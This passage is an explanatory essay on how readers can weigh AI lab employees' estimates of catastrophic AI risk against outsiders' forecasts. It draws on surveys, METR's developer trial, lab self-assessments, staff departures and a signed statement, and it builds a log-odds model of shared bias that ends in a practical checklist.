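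The virologists' large errors are hard to blame on self-interest. If the public believes that beginners can build viruses, laboratories will probably face stricter rules, including theirs. Another explanation is that people who have done a procedure hundreds of times forget how hard it was at first. AI lab employees who use AI all day may make the same mistake about what someone new to it could do.

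Parry and colleagues also asked for the chance that people would cause a disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose, that killed at least 100,000 or did $1 trillion of damage. The median was 0.3% for the whole group and 0.18% for the 15 forecasters who had best predicted how AI would affect laboratory work. Estimates differed far more within each group. In the whole group, the top quarter gave at least 1% and the bottom quarter at most 0.005%, a 200-fold difference. Even the 15 most accurate forecasters disagreed widely about the risk, with a 70-fold difference by the same comparison.

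Three months later, 65 of the 77 took a second survey. Learning the outcome had lowered the median estimate only slightly, from 0.3% to 0.2%. Thirty kept the same estimate, 26 lowered it and nine raised it. When Parry and colleagues asked them to imagine a later experiment in which AI made beginners five times as likely to succeed, the median rose to 0.7%.

In a smaller survey, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked eight experts with experience forecasting AI and ten superforecasters how likely AI progress was to become three times as fast by 2029. The experts' median was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%. When both groups assumed that AI had beaten human researchers at month-long projects, the medians became 20.5% and 18%, so seeing AI do this would bring the two groups close to agreement.

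No such evidence brought the experts and superforecasters closer to agreement about harm. For each of four extreme events, including a disaster on the scale of COVID, the experts' median estimate was over 18% and the superforecasters' was under 0.5%. Both groups raised their estimates when they supposed that AI progress had become three or even ten times faster, but the gap remained. Eighteen people are too few to support strong conclusions about experts in general. But scored forecasts can only check the part of a risk estimate about how powerful AI becomes, and most of the disagreement in this survey was about the harm it would then do.

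### When people grade their own work

The best reason to listen to insiders is their firsthand experience, and the best test of its reliability comes from programmers. In early 2025 METR recruited 16 experienced developers to complete 246 real tasks on open-source software they knew well. For each task, METR decided at random whether the developer could use AI. The developers expected AI to cut the time they needed by 24%. Afterwards they believed AI had cut it by 20%, but they had taken 19% longer with AI.

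These developers had used the tools themselves and had little to gain from overstating the benefits, yet they sincerely believed the tools had saved them time when they had actually slowed them down. Outsiders did no better, as the economists and machine learning experts METR consulted had predicted time savings of nearly 40%.

METR's later work shows how quickly such a result can go out of date. It began a new round in August 2025 with more developers and better tools. In February 2026 it reported that returning developers now took about 18% less time with AI and new recruits 4% less, though both margins of error included no change. METR thought the true saving was probably larger, because some developers had refused to work without AI and others had held back the tasks where it would help most. In the first study, by contrast, people's impressions had been too favorable to AI.

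Labs now make claims about their own progress based partly on impressions like these. In October 2025 Sam Altman said OpenAI aimed to have an "automated AI research intern" by September 2026 and a true automated researcher by March 2028. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had met the first goal. OpenAI had chosen the milestone, defined it, and judged whether it had been met. Companies also have some discretion in how they report earnings, but auditors check their accounts.

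OpenAI published figures that outsiders can assess. In November, it estimated that in October its agents had completed without help 46% of the assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The rate was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing code that serves models to users. Calling an agent with that record an intern is a subjective judgment. The rise from March to October is better evidence than the label, but it depends on which tasks staff assign. The figures understate the improvement if staff give the agents harder work as their trust grows, and overstate it if staff stop assigning tasks the agents tend to fail.

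Self-grading also affects forecasts by other people. Four of AI Digest's questions for 2025 asked whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median forecaster gave a 30% chance that the rating for biological, chemical and nuclear risks would go from "medium" to "high", and it did. But OpenAI made that decision, so the result depended on both the models and the company's judgment. OpenAI also dropped persuasion from its list of risks during the year, so nobody could score the question about it.

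Anthropic has used staff surveys in its system cards, the documents labs publish about how they tested a new model. The surveys help the company decide whether a model can do the work of a junior researcher, which would require stricter safeguards.

| Model | Who answered | Could it replace a junior researcher? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 18 staff, mostly heavy users of its coding tool | none thought so |
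| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 16 staff | none thought it could within three months |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 18 staff | one thought it already could, and four gave it an even chance within three months |

The samples are small and far from random. If 18 randomly chosen employees all said no, as many as 15% of the staff might still say yes. Heavy users know the tool best, but they also like it most.

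The way Anthropic handled the answers matters more than the number of people. In the Opus 4.6 survey, some staff first gave answers suggesting the model was closer to the threshold. Anthropic went back to them, and they revised their views after discussing the question. They may have misread it. But a company that rechecks only the answers it finds alarming can move the result in only one direction, even if everyone is honest. It could fix this by also going back to an equal number of people who had said no. With Mythos Preview, Anthropic published the numbers without holding a similar conversation, though it wrote that it suspected one would lower them.

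In the same surveys, staff reported large gains from using the models, and half of those who answered about Opus 4.5 thought it had at least doubled their output. Given the results of METR's trial, these answers are better treated as a measure of how productive staff felt.

### Insiders who leave

Leaving a lab removes the influence of the salary, the press office and daily contact with colleagues. If those pressures had been pushing a person's risk estimate up or down, it should move back in the other direction after they leave.

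Comparing insiders' estimates from before and after they leave is a sound idea, but few people have given both. Paul Christiano, who worked on alignment at OpenAI until 2021, is one of the better cases. In 2019 he put the loss from failing to align AI at about 10% of the future's expected value. In 2023 he put the chance of an AI takeover at 22%. The two answers could be consistent, because a takeover need not destroy all the future's value. Christiano also warned that his numbers vary from day to day, and that he might say 50% one day and 33% or 66% on another, so the higher figure is weak evidence that his view changed.

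Geoffrey Hinton says he changed his mind in the months before he left Google, after seeing what the newest language models could do. His new belief led him to resign, so his resignation can't have caused it. The same difficulty applies to Coxon's posts, since he left because he was already alarmed.

Even a full list of departing employees' estimates would mislead if worried employees are more likely to leave. Suppose a lab has 100 employees, of whom 20 put the risk at 30% and 80 put it at 5%, for an average of 10%. In one year, five of the 20 worried employees leave, along with four of the other 80. The nine who leave have an average estimate of about 19%, and the 91 who stay have an average of about 9%. An outsider would see that the leavers' average is twice as high and might conclude that the lab had been suppressing their views, although nobody's view had changed.

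The gap between the former staff we hear from and the staff who stay is probably wider than that. People who leave to start a software company have little reason to post about extinction. Those who do speak may have new pressures, such as a job at an advocacy group or a book to sell. Many don't leave the industry. Jan Leike went from OpenAI to Anthropic within weeks, so he was still an insider when he made his later statements.

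A useful study would ask staff for a risk estimate every year, in the same words, and keep asking them after they leave, even if they leave quietly. A change in one person's answer would then be informative if it were larger than their usual year-to-year variation.

### A statement with 1,171 signatures

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of AI companies published a statement, *Pacing the Frontier*. It warns of "a real risk" that AI development speeds up beyond people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. It asks the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to deliberately slow automated AI research.

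Alarm at the labs extends beyond a few dissidents and safety teams. The signatories include Dario Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta AI, and OpenAI's chief research officer. The statement proposes being able to slow the research these people run.

The executives' names also make the signatures below them less informative, because agreeing with an employer takes much less courage than contradicting one. An Anthropic engineer who signed was agreeing with the chief executive, and could have felt some pressure to join in. Someone who signed at a company whose leaders had not signed would have taken more of a risk. Signing alongside more than a thousand people is also safer than posting on X under one's own name.

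The statement contains no probability, so an employee who puts the risk at 2% could sign it as easily as one who puts it at 50%. The personal comments published with it suggest that the signers' views do vary that widely. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote of a "deadly race towards an intelligence explosion", while Laura Weidinger of Google reasoned from the possibility that AI will change the world as much as electricity did. Readers also can't use the 1,171 signatures to work out what share of staff are worried. The companies employ many thousands of people, and someone who didn't sign may disagree, may fear a manager's reaction or may never have seen the text.

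Self-interest could explain the request too. A slowdown that applied to everyone would protect the labs already in front, much as Andrew Ng argued about regulation. The statement says that each company faces intense pressure not to slow down alone, but a market leader would say that as readily as someone who was sincerely worried. We would have to see whether the signatories still wanted a pause if it meant their own company lost its lead.

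The signatures could serve as the public half of a two-audience test. Researchers could ask the same people anonymously how likely they think a catastrophe is, then compare the answers with what they have said under their own names. The comparison would show whether their public statements overstate or understate the risk they privately estimate. Coxon reports such a difference, saying that executives are more frightened in private.

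### Anthropic's delay

Anthropic has accepted delays because of its worries about AI. On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced that the company had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. He said that no incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve, and said it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable.

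A delay like this is harder to fake than a statement in an interview. Investors were already nervous, since the company's value had fallen towards $1 trillion that month. If the delay lowered that value by even 0.1%, it cost shareholders about $1 billion.

But outsiders can't see how much Anthropic is giving up. Smaller-scale research continues, and Anthropic can use the idle computing power to serve customers. It might have needed some of the six weeks anyway to finish its data or security work. It may also benefit from looking responsible, less than three months after its alignment lead said publicly that the company had no plan for superintelligence.

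Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a group led by the former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo, gave a median estimate that the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by two to three days. The effect is that small partly because the company's other research continues during the delay.

The gesture could be sincere even though it had little effect on safety, because the evidence of sincerity is how much the company gave up. But we can't work out Amodei's p(doom) from the delay. If he thought that six weeks of better security would lower the chance of extinction by one in 10,000, that would be worth 800,000 lives on average, and he could justify the delay as easily with a p(doom) of 1% as with his published 25%. The short length of the delay doesn't show that he privately believes in a lower number either. A lab leader who thinks that rivals will keep going, and that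 they are less careful, has a reason to stop only briefly however frightened he is.

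## Decide how much weight an insider's estimate gets

Scored forecasts and personal sacrifices help a reader judge insiders, but the reader still has to turn an insider's stated 10% risk into a number to act on. One way is to start from the outsiders' estimate and decide how far to move towards the insiders'. Under plausible assumptions, one insider should move the reader about a third of the way, and a hundred insiders only about half. The other 99 add little because insiders may all be wrong in the same way.

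### A model of insiders' errors

The arithmetic works best in log odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p). On this scale, 2% is −3.89 and 10% is −2.20. Adding 0.7 doubles the odds from any starting point, so it turns 1% into 2% and 10% into 18%. Adding or subtracting on this scale never produces a probability below 0 or above 1.

*Probability aggregation in time-series* (2014), a statistical paper on combining experts' forecasts, uses this scale and models each forecast as a hidden value plus bias plus random noise. The hidden value is the event's probability given all the information available at the time, which makes sense even for something that can happen only once. The same idea works for insiders:

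stated estimate = truth + shared bias + individual noise

Here, the truth means the probability a fully informed and impartial person would give. Shared bias is the error all insiders have in common, perhaps because they talk mostly to each other or because the lab hired people who already agreed. Individual noise is whatever makes one insider's estimate differ from a colleague's.

*Partial Information Framework* (2015) describes the usual procedure, which is to remove the bias from forecasts and then combine them. A line fitted to past forecasts can correct the bias of stock analysts, but nobody can fit one to estimates of extinction risk. So the reader has to guess how large the insiders' bias might be.

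The model needs three standard deviations, all in log odds:

- s is the uncertainty of the outside estimate, or how far it is likely to be from the truth.
- σ_b is the likely size of the shared bias, in either direction.
- σ_e is the likely size of one insider's individual noise.

The weight follows in a few steps:

1. Average the estimates of n insiders. Their individual noise partly cancels, and its variance falls from σ_e² to σ_e²/n.
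2. The shared bias doesn't cancel, because every estimate contains the same amount of it. The error of the average therefore has variance σ_b² + σ_e²/n.
3. Mix the two estimates, with weight w on the insiders' average and 1 − w on the outsiders' estimate. If the two groups' errors are unrelated, the error of the mix has variance (1 − w)²s² + w²(σ_b² + σ_e²/n).
4. Choose the w that makes this variance smallest:

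w = s² / (s² + σ_b² + σ_e²/n)

The number of insiders appears only in the last term, so asking more of them shrinks that term towards zero but doesn't reduce the shared bias. The weight therefore can never exceed s²/(s² + σ_b²). Doubling all three standard deviations leaves the weight unchanged, so a reader needs only their relative sizes. *A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities* (Kahn, 2012) likewise shows that the relative accuracy of experts is enough, in a more general model that also allows for bias and dependence between them.

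### From 2% towards 10%

Suppose outsiders put the risk at 2%, insiders average 10% for the same event and deadline, and all three standard deviations are 1. For one insider, w is 1/(1 + 1 + 1), or a third. In log-odds, the two estimates are −3.89 and −2.20, a gap of 1.69. Adding a third of that gap, 0.56, to −3.89 gives −3.33, which is about 3.5%.

| Insiders who answer | Weight on their average | Combined estimate |
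|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 3.5% |
| 4 | 44% | 4.2% |
| 10 | 48% | 4.4% |
| 100 | 50% | 4.5% |

*Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) shows that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones. With these inputs, the first four colleagues add more information than the next ninety-six. A hundred colleagues are worth slightly less than two insiders with unrelated biases, and no number of colleagues would be worth more than two.

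The standard deviations of 1 are illustrative. The middle half of the answers at the Summit on Existential Security ran from 14% to 50%, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 1.3, so 1 is a little low for individual noise. For the outside estimate, a standard deviation of 1 means the reader puts about a two-thirds chance on the truth being between 0.7% and 5.3%. That seems, if anything, too confident, given how much outside groups disagree.

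The shared bias is the hardest to pin down. The best available comparison comes from Google's internal markets, where employees bet play money on questions such as how many users a product would attract. *Using Prediction Markets to Track Information Flows* (Cowgill, Wolfers and Zitzewitz, 2008) found that when a question had two possible answers, the one better for Google traded at an average of 46% but proved correct only about 20% of the time. That is an error of about 1.2 in log odds, even though employees could win prizes for being right. The questions concerned Google's own business, so the figure doesn't apply directly to extinction risk, but the results show that a shared bias of around 1 is possible among capable people at a technology company.

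Changing one input at a time, with a hundred insiders, shows which of them matter:

| Change | Combined estimate |
|---|---|
| none | 4.5% |
| individual noise of 2 instead of 1 | 4.5% |
| shared bias of 0.5 instead of 1 | 7.3% |
| shared bias of 2 instead of 1 | 2.8% |
| outside uncertainty of 0.5 instead of 1 | 2.8% |
| outside uncertainty of 2 instead of 1 | 7.3% |
| outside estimate of 0.38% instead of 2% | 2.0% |
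| outside estimate of 5% instead of 2% | 7.1% |

The weight depends on the ratio of the shared bias to the outside uncertainty, so the two matter equally. The choice of outside estimate matters about as much. Surveys can help a reader choose that estimate, but almost nothing measures the bias that insiders share, so a bad guess about σ_b is the most likely source of error in the answer.

The calculations so far assume that the shared bias is as likely to push insiders' numbers up as down. A reader who has reason to think it leans one way should shift the insiders' average before applying the weight. If insiders understate the risk by 0.7, meaning that they publish half the odds they should, their 10% becomes 18% and the combined estimate is about 6.3%. If they overstate it by 0.7, their 10% becomes 5% and the combined estimate is about 3.2%. In this example, the answer to whether fear of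 AI helps companies sell shares would move the combined estimate only within the range from 3.2% to 6.3%. That difference matters, but less than the choice between a shared bias of 0.5 and one of 2.

### When the adviser's motives are uncertain

In the model, insiders make errors but don't react to their audience. *An Analysis of Stock Recommendations* (Morgan and Stocken, 2003) studies advisers who do, in a setting where investors don't know whether an analyst shares their interests or wants to push the price up. Any such doubt, however small, prevents even a well-meaning analyst from conveying all of her information. Under certain conditions she can credibly convey bad news, but never good news.

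Investors can believe bad news from an analyst because a biased analyst would never send it, but good news could come from either a biased analyst or an honest one. In *Reputation acquisition of underwriter analysts*, Wang (2009) calculates how far good news can raise investors' estimates. Suppose investors think a share is worth $50, with a standard deviation of $10, and an honest analyst learns that it is worth $65. She loses influence because investors can't tell her from a biased analyst. If they think there is an even chance that she is biased, Wang's formula implies that nothing she writes can raise their estimate above about $53. If they are 90% sure that she is honest, the limit is about $59.

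Real forecasts are lopsided in the same way. *Credibility and Cheap Talk of Securities Analysts* (Blanes i Vidal, 2003) found that when an analyst forecast earnings 10 cents a share above the consensus, actual earnings were only 2 cents above it on average. When the forecast was 10 cents below, earnings were 13 cents below. Investors seem to have known this, because the good news raised the share price by 0.15% on the day and the bad news lowered it by 0.7%. Good news from analysts who had usually been too optimistic didn't raise the price at all.

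Investors can tell which news an analyst's employer would welcome, so they can believe the analyst more when the news is unwelcome. With AI, people disagree about which risk estimates an employer would welcome. Someone who thinks fear sells shares will believe an insider who says 0.1% and discount one who says 10%, while someone who thinks fear scares investors away will do the opposite. Both are reasoning correctly from their own suspicion. A reader who takes both suspicions seriously should discount unusually high and unusually low estimates alike. Assuming that insiders share a bias that could go in either direction has roughly this effect.

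A speaker's job sometimes shows which way their incentives would bias an estimate. If the head of a safety team says that the danger is negligible, she weakens the case for her own budget, so her statement deserves more weight than the same one from the head of sales.

Wang also considers an analyst and an investor who deal with each other repeatedly. A biased analyst then has a reason to be honest most of the time, because being trusted is valuable. When she does mislead, she loses nothing more by giving a poor company the highest rating. In Wang's data, recommendations from lead underwriters' analysts did worse than other analysts' only among the "strong buys". A long record of honesty therefore offers the least protection on the claim that the adviser gains most from making.

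### For and against deferring to insiders

Goldman's *Experts* (2001) lists what a layperson can go on when experts disagree: the arguments each side gives, how many other experts agree, credentials, interests that might distort judgment, and track records. Goldman thinks track records may be the best of these. Insiders do very well by these standards on what AI will be able to do, since many of them build it and they have forecast its progress better than most outsiders, but they have no track record on whether it will kill people.

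The main argument for deferring to insiders is that they have private information. Axios reports that Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's work on supervising AI systems more capable than their overseers, wrote in September 2026 that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Senior staff may be more concerned because they know more, which would be a reason to give their estimates weight. But they have usually also spent longer among worried colleagues, and they may own more shares, either of which could also explain the pattern.

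In *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, on the blog of the AI safety organization Redwood Research, Buck and Anders try to estimate how much insiders know that others don't. Buck's median guess is that joining a lab would currently teach him about as much as seeing now what he will know in 2.5 months. He is a well-connected researcher who hears a lot of gossip, so the figure would be larger for most people. He says lab staff he asked gave similar answers, though nobody has done a proper survey.

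The guess is low because labs now release models soon after training them, whereas OpenAI finished the main training of GPT-4 about seven months before its release and kept its first reasoning model, o1, secret for about ten months. Employees also learn little about rival labs, and their own employer doesn't tell them everything. They do know much more about how their lab trains its models to behave and what goes wrong in that training. Some employees told Buck that this knowledge had moderately changed their view of the risk, and others said it hadn't had much effect.

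If that is about right, private information can't explain a fivefold gap for long. Most of what Hubinger knew in early September 2026 would have reached people like Buck by the end of November. Informed outsiders who still put the risk at 2% would then be disagreeing with him about what the evidence means. But Buck and Anders warn that insiders' advantage could grow sharply if AI speeds up research at one leading lab and that lab starts delaying the release of its best models. That would be a reason to give insiders' estimates more weight.

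One argument against deferring to insiders about risk is that no lab dismisses anyone for a badly judged p(doom). Labs do weed out engineers whose models don't work, which is a good reason to trust the remaining ones about models. Hiring may also bias insiders' risk estimates. *Irresponsible Companies Can Be Made of Responsible Employees* argues that a company could accept a serious risk of extinction even though virtually every employee would prefer not to, for example by hiring people whose beliefs are biased in a convenient direction. The shared bias would still be large even if every employee were sincere.

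The two cases apply to different parts of a risk estimate, so a reader should give insiders more weight on what AI will be able to do than on the harm it will then cause. Suppose the weight is 75% on the chance that superintelligent AI arrives within ten years and 25% on the chance that it then kills everyone:

| | Outsiders | Insiders | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement mostly about arrival | 20% × 10% = 2% | 50% × 20% = 10% | 41% × 12% = 5.0% |
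| Disagreement mostly about harm | 20% × 10% = 2% | 25% × 40% = 10% | 24% × 15% = 3.5% |

The two groups publish the same totals in both rows, so a reader needs the separate parts to know which row applies.

### Common mistakes

The formula starts from the outsiders' estimate, but that estimate can also be biased or wrong. Academics compete for grants, and Goldman notes that a whole research community may overstate its evidence to attract funding. Superforecasters have little to gain, but they have underestimated AI's progress. People also move between the groups. Paul Christiano left OpenAI in 2021 and joined its board in September 2026, according to Axios, so a survey in between could have counted him as an outsider.

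The sign of this mistake is an outside estimate without a range. A reader who writes down only "2%" has in effect set s close to zero, so no insider, however well informed, can change the answer. A related problem arises if the outsiders have already moved towards the insiders after hearing from them, because mixing in the insiders' number would then count it twice. The expert panel made its forecasts in May and June 2026, before Hubinger's post, so they avoid this problem in that case. But Amodei's 25% had been public since 2025, so the panel may already have taken it into account.

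A reader who cuts an insider's 10% to 5% because lab employees exaggerate, and then gives the 5% very little weight because lab employees are biased, has corrected for the same bias twice. The shift should remove the average bias the reader expects, and σ_b should cover only the uncertainty that remains. If good evidence showed that insiders overstate the risk by 0.7, the reader would know more about their bias than before, and σ_b might fall from 1 to 0.5. With a hundred insiders, the shift alone gives 3.2%. The shift and the smaller σ_b together give 4.3%, close to the 4.5% the reader had before learning about the exaggeration.

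Investors can also make the mistake of correcting for a conflict of interest twice. Malmendier and Shanthikumar found that large investors already discount recommendations from affiliated analysts. If a share hardly rises after an affiliated analyst rates it a "strong buy", an investor who marks it down further because of the conflict is probably repeating a correction that large investors have already made.

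A reader who treated colleagues as independent and ignored their shared bias would give a hundred insiders a weight of 99% and arrive at 9.9% instead of 4.5%. Arguments that rely on the 1,171 signatures on *Pacing the Frontier*, or on "everyone at the lab thinks so", often contain this mistake.

Cowgill and colleagues compared Google employees' bets with where they sat. Employees who shared an office made the most similar bets, and the similarity faded with distance along the same floor. The bets of people on different floors of the same building were no more alike than those of people in different cities. Google moved its staff about every 90 days, which let the researchers check that the company wasn't just seating like-minded people together. So neighbors do influence each other, and their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

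Suppose a junior researcher agrees with her team's leader 80% of the time, whether the leader is right or wrong. Goldman's general argument implies that her agreement adds no evidence that the leader is right, because she would have been just as likely to agree with a mistake. Coady, in *When experts disagree*, replies that the principle behind this isn't true in general. One exception is a researcher who chose her leader after checking how well several possible ones reasoned, since her choice is some evidence that the leader reasons well. The principle still holds for someone who took the job first and acquired the opinion afterwards.

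Asking people at several labs helps more than asking more people at one. Suppose half the variance of the shared bias is common to the whole industry and the other half is specific to each lab. A hundred insiders spread evenly over five labs would then move the combined estimate to 5.5%, compared with 4.5% if all hundred worked at one lab.

It is a mistake to dismiss an argument because of who makes it. The weight given to an insider's estimate applies to a bare number, which outsiders can't examine. An argument's premises are true or false whoever states them. Whether Hubinger is right that Anthropic has no plan for aligning superintelligence doesn't depend on whether he owns shares. A reply that mentions the speaker's equity but none of the speaker's reasons is a sign of this mistake.

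Interests affect what experts conclude. Goldman cites a study of research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of nonprofit-funded studies reached unfavorable conclusions, compared with 5% of company-funded ones. Perhaps the companies only funded studies of drugs that already looked promising. The difference justifies suspicion of a company's summary, but finding out whether a particular drug works still requires looking at the trial.

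Many arguments about AI are too technical for most readers to check, but Goldman suggests that a layperson can still watch how a debate goes. If one side answers every objection and the other doesn't, that is some evidence of who understands the subject, though a smooth talker can give the same impression. A reader who is persuaded by an insider's argument should give less weight to the insider's estimate, since the estimate probably rests on the same argument.

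### A checklist

1. Find an outside estimate for the same event, deadline and conditions, preferably from before the insider spoke.
2. Give the outside estimate a range as well as a middle.
3. Ask which way this particular speaker's position pushes, and shift the number only if there is evidence of the direction.
4. Guess how large an error the speaker's colleagues could share, and compare it with the outside range.
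5. Count any number of colleagues at one lab as about two people.
6. If the insider separates what AI will do from the harm it will cause, weight the two parts separately.
7. Judge the insider's arguments on their premises.
8. Repeat the calculation with half and with twice the shared bias, and keep the whole range.

If outsiders put the risk at 2% and a hundred insiders average 10%, the last step gives a range of 2.8% to 7.3%. A single figure such as 4.5% would look more precise than the evidence allows.

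### What would justify a larger weight

Insiders can earn more weight by making their shared bias smaller or easier to measure. It would help most if they published the two parts that make up their risk estimate, and next if they disclosed what they own and when they can sell it. Cowgill and Zitzewitz show in *Stock Compensation and Employee Attention* that when a company's share price rises, its employees become more optimistic about the company that day. The effect fades within a day or two. Effects on mood and many kinds of behavior are larger for employees with bigger grants of shares and options. Nobody has tested whether a rise in share price also changes employees' estimates of extinction risk. At a lab whose shares trade publicly, someone could check this if they knew the date of each estimate and the size of the speaker's holding.

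Employees should also say whether a confidentiality agreement limits what they can disclose, and whether the press office approved the statement.

An anonymous survey would do more than any of these disclosures, because it removes the reasons to adjust an answer to suit the public or a manager. If those reasons account for half the variance of the shared bias, and a hundred insiders still averaged 10% anonymously, their weight would rise from 50% to 66% and the combined estimate from 4.5% to 5.9%. The rest of the bias would remain, because people who sincerely overestimate or underestimate the danger would do so anonymously too.

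The labs shouldn't run the survey themselves. *Call on AI companies publish your whistleblowing policies* reports that many lab employees don't know, understand or trust their employers' internal reporting systems, and one employee said that even asking about them felt uncomfortable. People who won't use an internal hotline are unlikely to say in an internal survey that their employer may end the world. An outside organization could ask staff at several labs the same question on the same day, then publish the full spread of answers, each lab's response rate, and separate results for safety teams and other staff.

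Staff could also bet on questions that will be settled soon, such as whether the next model will need stricter safeguards or whether a safety team will finish its tests before a release. The results would show whether a lab's employees tend to be too optimistic or too pessimistic about matters closely related to the danger, as Google's markets did for its business. *Corporate Prediction Markets* (Cowgill and Zitzewitz, 2015) lists obstacles to such markets inside companies, including few traders, weak incentives and participants with ulterior motives. At Google, new employees were among the most optimistic traders, and errors shrank as people gained experience, so a lab's first few rounds of betting would probably overstate how biased its staff are.
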